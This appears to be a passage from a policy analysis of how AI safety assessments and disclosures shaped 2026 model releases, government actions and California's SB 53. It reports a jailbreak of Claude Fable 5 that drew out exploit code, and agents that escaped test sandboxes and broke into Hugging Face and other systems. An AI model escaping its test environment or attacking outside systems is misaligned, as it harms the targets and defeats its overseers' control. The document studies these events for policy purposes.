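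The evidence on exploits supports Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one scale and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the earlier comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

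The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in model usage credits, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had apparently found most of curl's flaws already.

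Epoch AI concluded that the abilities weren't just hype, and that making them widely available would probably force companies to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks. This supports some restriction, but it can't show how long the restriction needed to last or who should have had access. Anthropic alone made those choices. The release decision therefore rested on private testing and the company's own judgment, and most of the public evidence came later.

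Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 came with safeguards against infrastructure hacking and sensitive biology questions. The model was no less capable, so the case for releasing it depended on the safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch.

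### The government steps in

Until the summer of 2026, the US government had left release decisions to the companies. That changed within a month.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI and security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic withdraws them |
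| 26 June | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for sharing "covered frontier models" with the government. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models are covered. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners.

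A classified benchmark, like AILuminate's hidden prompts, is harder to train for, but the public can't check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that is dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology could fall below the threshold.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department stopped a release without using that section.

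### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department three days after launch. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut the models down for everyone.

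The letter didn't explain the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the withdrawal did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had a stake in the results because it wanted its product available again, but it named the models, so others can check them.

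The withdrawal wasn't based on a published threshold. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed standard for when a model is too dangerous. The article adds that the government's poor relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive. The government may have had evidence it didn't share, and it is reasonable to worry about a new model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

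Testing had more influence on the model's return. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to help its evaluators, and computing power for its research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a standoff that ended in a fragile truce, which these promises may have helped bring about. Outsiders can't tell how much the filter and the promises each contributed to the model's return.

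The dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could learn the technique.

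On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the last two, because the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. With a shared scale, the government and the company would have argued about the same four criteria, though the scale wouldn't have settled whether to withdraw Fable 5.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

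OpenAI had planned an ordinary public launch for GPT-5.6, but it showed the models to the government first and, at the government's request, limited them to a small group of partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 government-approved organizations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that two White House offices had raised concerns, and that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models. The criteria for approving customers were unclear.

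OpenAI's framework didn't require the limited preview, as far as the published results show. GPT-5.6 was below the Critical threshold, and OpenAI considered the model's safeguards its strongest yet. In one passage, OpenAI also attributes the phased release to uncertainty about the model's abilities. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited preview "bad news" and blamed the government's request, so political judgment seems to have been decisive. The delay lasted about twelve days.

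*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these two cases make the framework voluntary in name only. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The center is a liberal advocacy group and a critic of the president, but it concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Anthropic's models. Its strongest point is that if the rules are secret, a president could approve one company's model, delay a competitor's and choose who gets early access, and nobody outside could show that the treatment was unequal.

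The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that by mid-October the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the center's analysis, so the two articles are not independent sources.

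The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the worry about political power but prefers a different remedy. It argues that developers could agree, without a new law, to share models with CAISI a few weeks before release if the models have important new abilities. Companies would still make the release decision, and if one ignored a bad result, the government could do little except use a tool such as export controls again.

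In June and July, one company needed the government's permission to restore its models and another waited for clearance. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of those events, but two cases in one month are weaker evidence of a lasting system. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

### What government testers contributed

Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. The clearest public contribution in these cases came from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on short hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in full in three of ten attempts, and no other model had done so. Epoch AI relied partly on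 the institute's results, so government testing helped outsiders check a claim for which Anthropic would otherwise have been the main source.

As far as outsiders can tell, the institute's tests didn't cause the restriction on Mythos Preview. Testing also didn't prevent Fable 5 from being withdrawn. In the weeks before its launch, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The US government then acted on a single narrow jailbreak that someone else had found. Testing before release had evidently not settled how much remaining risk the government would accept.

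Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of these releases don't mention any result from a government institute that stopped or delayed a model. Such a result could exist, because much of this testing is confidential. The one documented effect is on safeguards. Anthropic worked with the government on the filter it added to Fable 5.

### Did an index score change a release?

None of these decisions depended on a public index score. Anthropic's statements on Fable 5 and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 explain the restrictions in detail without citing one. Index scores are unlikely to affect release decisions, because the indices mostly assess models that are already on the market.

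An index could still influence a company's next release. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey for the AI Safety Index was "already having an impact in internal discussions". His evidence was that more than half the companies had answered it, after very little interest at first. That suggests the companies care about their grades, but answering a survey is a much smaller step than delaying a model, and Axios reports no release that changed. Mistral, which received the lowest score, disputed the method, telling Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose business users can build in the safety controls they need.

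## Do lawmakers, regulators and public buyers use the assessments?

Lawmakers have borrowed requirements, and sometimes experts, from the teams that assess AI companies. US federal agencies now have to ask for a model card or a similar document when they buy a language model. But there seems to be no public case in which an index score changed a law, an enforcement action or a purchase. Of the disclosures made in 2026, politicians responded most to reports of models that had escaped from tests.

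The table grades the main cases by the strength of the evidence that an assessment influenced officials. The weakest evidence is a citation. A law or contract that borrows one of the assessment's requirements is stronger evidence, and the strongest is a decision that would have gone differently without the assessment.

| Case | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index and the EU's AI Act | Some requirements overlap, but a draft of the law came first | Possible borrowing |
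| Transparency Index and the EU's Code of Practice | A leader of the index helped write the Code | Probable borrowing |
| Transparency Index and a bill in Congress | The bill came two months after the index and never passed | Possible borrowing |
| California's expert report and SB 53 | The bill's author and a legislative committee both credit the report | Borrowed requirements |
| AI Safety Index and the Hugging Face attack | A news report on the attack mentions the index | Citation |
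| Incident disclosures and California's 2026 proposals | The governor revived ideas he had vetoed | Probably a changed decision |
| Model cards and US federal purchasing | Agencies must ask for a card or similar document | Borrowed requirement |

### Did the Transparency Index shape legislation?

Wan and colleagues claim that policymakers incorporated the 2023 edition of the index into the AI Act's transparency requirements and into the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress.

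The dates weaken the first claim, because the European Parliament adopted its own draft of the AI Act in June 2023, four months before the index came out. That draft already required developers of foundation models to document their computing power and training time, and to publish a summary of copyrighted training data. Negotiators didn't agree on the final text until December, so the index could still have affected the details. Its researchers later matched 30 of the 100 original indicators to the Act, but the overlap doesn't show which influenced the other.

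The Code of Practice is a better example of influence. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote it after helping to lead the index, but the influence probably came through his expertise rather than any company's score.

Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced the US bill in December 2023. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to set disclosure rules for foundation models. The bill may well have drawn on the index, given the timing and similar aim, although only 20 of the index's 100 indicators matched the bill. Congress didn't pass the bill, so any borrowing had no legal effect.

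### From an expert report to SB 53

The link between California's expert report and SB 53 is much easier to document. Governor Newsom convened the experts in September 2024, after he vetoed SB 1047. They published their final report on 17 June 2025 and did not endorse a particular bill.

At that point SB 53 was a smaller bill that would have created a public computing cluster and protected whistleblowers. Three weeks later, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, added the transparency requirements. He credited the experts' recommendations for the new provisions in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. In September, a California State Assembly analysis also described the bill as an attempt to implement the report.

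Lawmakers adopted only part of what the experts wanted. Fisher Phillips' *California unveils landmark AI policy blueprint*, a law firm's summary, lists four areas where the experts' report found particular gaps: training data, risk mitigation, internal safety evaluations and the effects of models after release. SB 53 covers mitigation and safety evaluations but not the other two. The experts also favored outside audits, which SB 53 doesn't require.

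The audits were in the bill until lawmakers removed them. According to the California State Assembly analysis, they made several changes to satisfy opponents:

- they dropped the independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- they raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- they made assessments of internal use confidential;
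- they limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Within a year of the last change, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, apparently without hurting anyone. The state concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack. A broader definition might have covered it, though SB 53 also excludes some behavior during evaluations.

Wiener's office also said that the bill would turn companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. This helps explain which ideas survived. The largest developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so a legal duty to publish them added little to what they had to do. They had made no similar promise about training data, the subject on which they are most secretive according to the Transparency Index. CalMatters (2025) reported that Bommasani hoped a separate California law on training data would provide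 some of the missing transparency.

The expert report may also have led Newsom to sign SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. But SB 53 was a far weaker bill, so he might have signed it without the report.

### What changed in 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, and OpenAI traced it to its own models days later. Other companies then checked their own records. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told California lawmakers in August that her company had reviewed 141,000 test logs because of the incident. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. Meta also disclosed an incident.

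Newsom responded quickly, ordering state agencies in September to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He also signed two laws to support independent assessment, one on organizations that verify the safety of AI systems and one creating a state registry of AI auditors.

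In November Governor Newsom's administration went further, proposing state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and emergency shutdown powers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments.

This is the decision that disclosure is most likely to have changed. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that Newsom maintains his 2024 veto was right at the time, which implies that something has changed since. But the incidents weren't the only pressure on him. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, and the press expects him to run for president in 2028.

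Indices played a much smaller part in this episode. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the AI Safety Index's finding that four companies had weakened their promises to pause, but only as context for the attack.

Lawmakers may also rely on other sources. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) is a transcript of the August hearing at which Guru spoke. In it, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin recommends that colleagues keep up with AI and cybersecurity through a national committee of state legislators and briefings from the AI companies and the state's Office of Emergency Services. Company staff know their models best but have an interest in what lawmakers conclude, so an independent assessment would be a useful check on the companies' briefings.

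### What California's regulators have received

The Office of Emergency Services has set up a secure portal for SB 53 reports, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public doesn't know how many reports have arrived. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, whether the portal had received any. Without giving a number, he replied that his staff were working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold.

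Snow's answer doesn't prove that the portal was empty, because the law restricts what the office can reveal. But under SB 53's default schedule, a large developer that had assessed its internal use should have sent about two summaries by then. Snow could probably have confirmed that some summaries had arrived without revealing their contents. According to Mission Local, Bauer-Kahan said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

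Snow also told the committee that the state had learned of the summer's incidents from voluntary public disclosures. His office briefed developers on their reporting duties afterwards. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That limit is reasonable for ordinary data breaches but harder to defend when hundreds of AI agents attack another company.

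The office's first public summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Legislators and the governor can see individual reports sooner, but CalMatters notes that even their copies may omit what companies call trade secrets.

### Enforcement through older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office wrote in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that its staff were also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

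California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in mid-November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But the unfair competition law lets the state sue over violations of other laws, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

The complaint shows how a regulator can use a company's public statements. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight, when in fact the company missed or ignored signs for weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A court has yet to decide whether these claims are true. If the state wins, companies will have a strong reason to make their safety statements accurate, but also a reason to make fewer of them.

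Other officials have also relied on general laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October over alleged harm to minors, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball), from the privacy association IAPP, describes reports of a widening FTC investigation into OpenAI and other developers. New York and Illinois can't yet enforce their own frontier AI laws.

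In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, assigned Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to set up federal incident reporting. Hashim and Irwin report that the task force also commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. A federal reporting system could cover incidents that fall below California's threshold, but Michael's assignment is only the first step toward building one.

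### What the EU AI Office has done

The AI Office's best-documented enforcement step is still the set of formal information requests it sent in August 2026. The Office has therefore started to use its powers, though a request isn't a finding that a company broke the law.

Outsiders can't easily judge the Office's work, because most of the documents it receives are confidential. The Office could persuade a developer to improve a safeguard without the public learning of it. An investigation that ends in a fine would also usually take longer than four months, so it is too early to conclude that enforcement is weak.

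### What public buyers ask for

The clearest use of disclosures in purchasing comes from the US Office of Management and Budget. Its December 2025 memorandum on buying large language models tells federal agencies to ask sellers for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- guidance for the people who will use the model;
- a way for those users to give feedback.

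This makes an otherwise voluntary document a requirement for companies that want to sell to the government. A developer that releases a model without a card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, would have to give federal buyers equivalent information.

The memorandum carries out a July 2025 executive order that requires the models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Reducing dangerous capabilities wasn't its main purpose, and it doesn't set a minimum score on any safety index. Anthropic's long model card and xAI's much shorter one could probably both meet the memorandum's request.

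A stricter rule could make much better use of the government's buying power. Agencies could ask developers for the number of questions in each risk test, human experts' scores and the names of outside evaluators. A developer that refused would lose the sale, which may be a bigger threat than a fine under SB 53.

State governments also adopt AI through partnerships with developers. Guru told the August hearing that California was one of the first two states to join an Anthropic program offering governments credits and training. She said the state's security operations center had used Anthropic's standard models to find 40 vulnerabilities in a short time. A government can learn from such results that a tool is useful, but it learns little about the risks that a model card is supposed to cover.

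### Do private buyers or insurers use the scores?

There seems to be no public example of a company choosing a model, or an insurer pricing a policy, because of an index score. Such decisions are usually private, so there may be unreported cases. Wan and colleagues include clients and investors among the people they hope their work will help, but this doesn't show that either group uses it.

The best indirect evidence that buyers use the assessments is that companies selling mainly to businesses score high on the Transparency Index. But if their customers do demand information, they could ask the seller directly without looking at the index.

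The scores are also of limited use to buyers. By the time the 2025 Transparency Index came out, many customers could choose newer models than the ones it had scored. Its total score combines facts a hospital might need, such as a model's risks, with facts it probably doesn't, such as how much water training used. An insurer would want to know how often a model causes losses, but none of the indices measures this.

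### Slow progress or a substitute for action?

Supporters of disclosure argue that it works slowly. Singer and colleagues point out that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Wan and colleagues report that some developers created internal processes to answer the 2024 Transparency Index. A company whose staff already collect this information can comply with a disclosure law more easily.

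Events in the summer of 2026 are also some evidence that disclosure can create a norm. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI's incident had become public, and reported what it found. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

Critics reply that disclosure took the place of stronger rules. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight of California's members of Congress opposed it in 2024, calling the underlying risks hypothetical. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Newsom's November proposals support that estimate, since they include safety standards and shutdown powers that he rejected two years earlier.

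It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. An annual audit might have missed a flaw in one test environment. A shutdown switch helps only if somebody notices the problem, and OpenAI says it didn't until Hugging Face told it.

The critics have a stronger argument about where the evidence came from. SB 53 was supposed to inform lawmakers, but they learned about the most important incidents of its first year from companies that disclosed them voluntarily. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that OpenAI's promised account of the attack would probably help the state more than SB 53's reports.

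Voluntary disclosure also lets the company limit what outsiders investigate. OpenAI allowed the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but only for the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. An official with the power to demand documents would not have had to accept those terms.

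The slow approach also depends on lawmakers acting on what they learn. California's legislature can amend a law within a year, and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Congress is much slower. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, argues that any federal version would need to let an agency update which companies and incidents it covers. Without that power, a federal disclosure law could keep collecting the wrong information for years.
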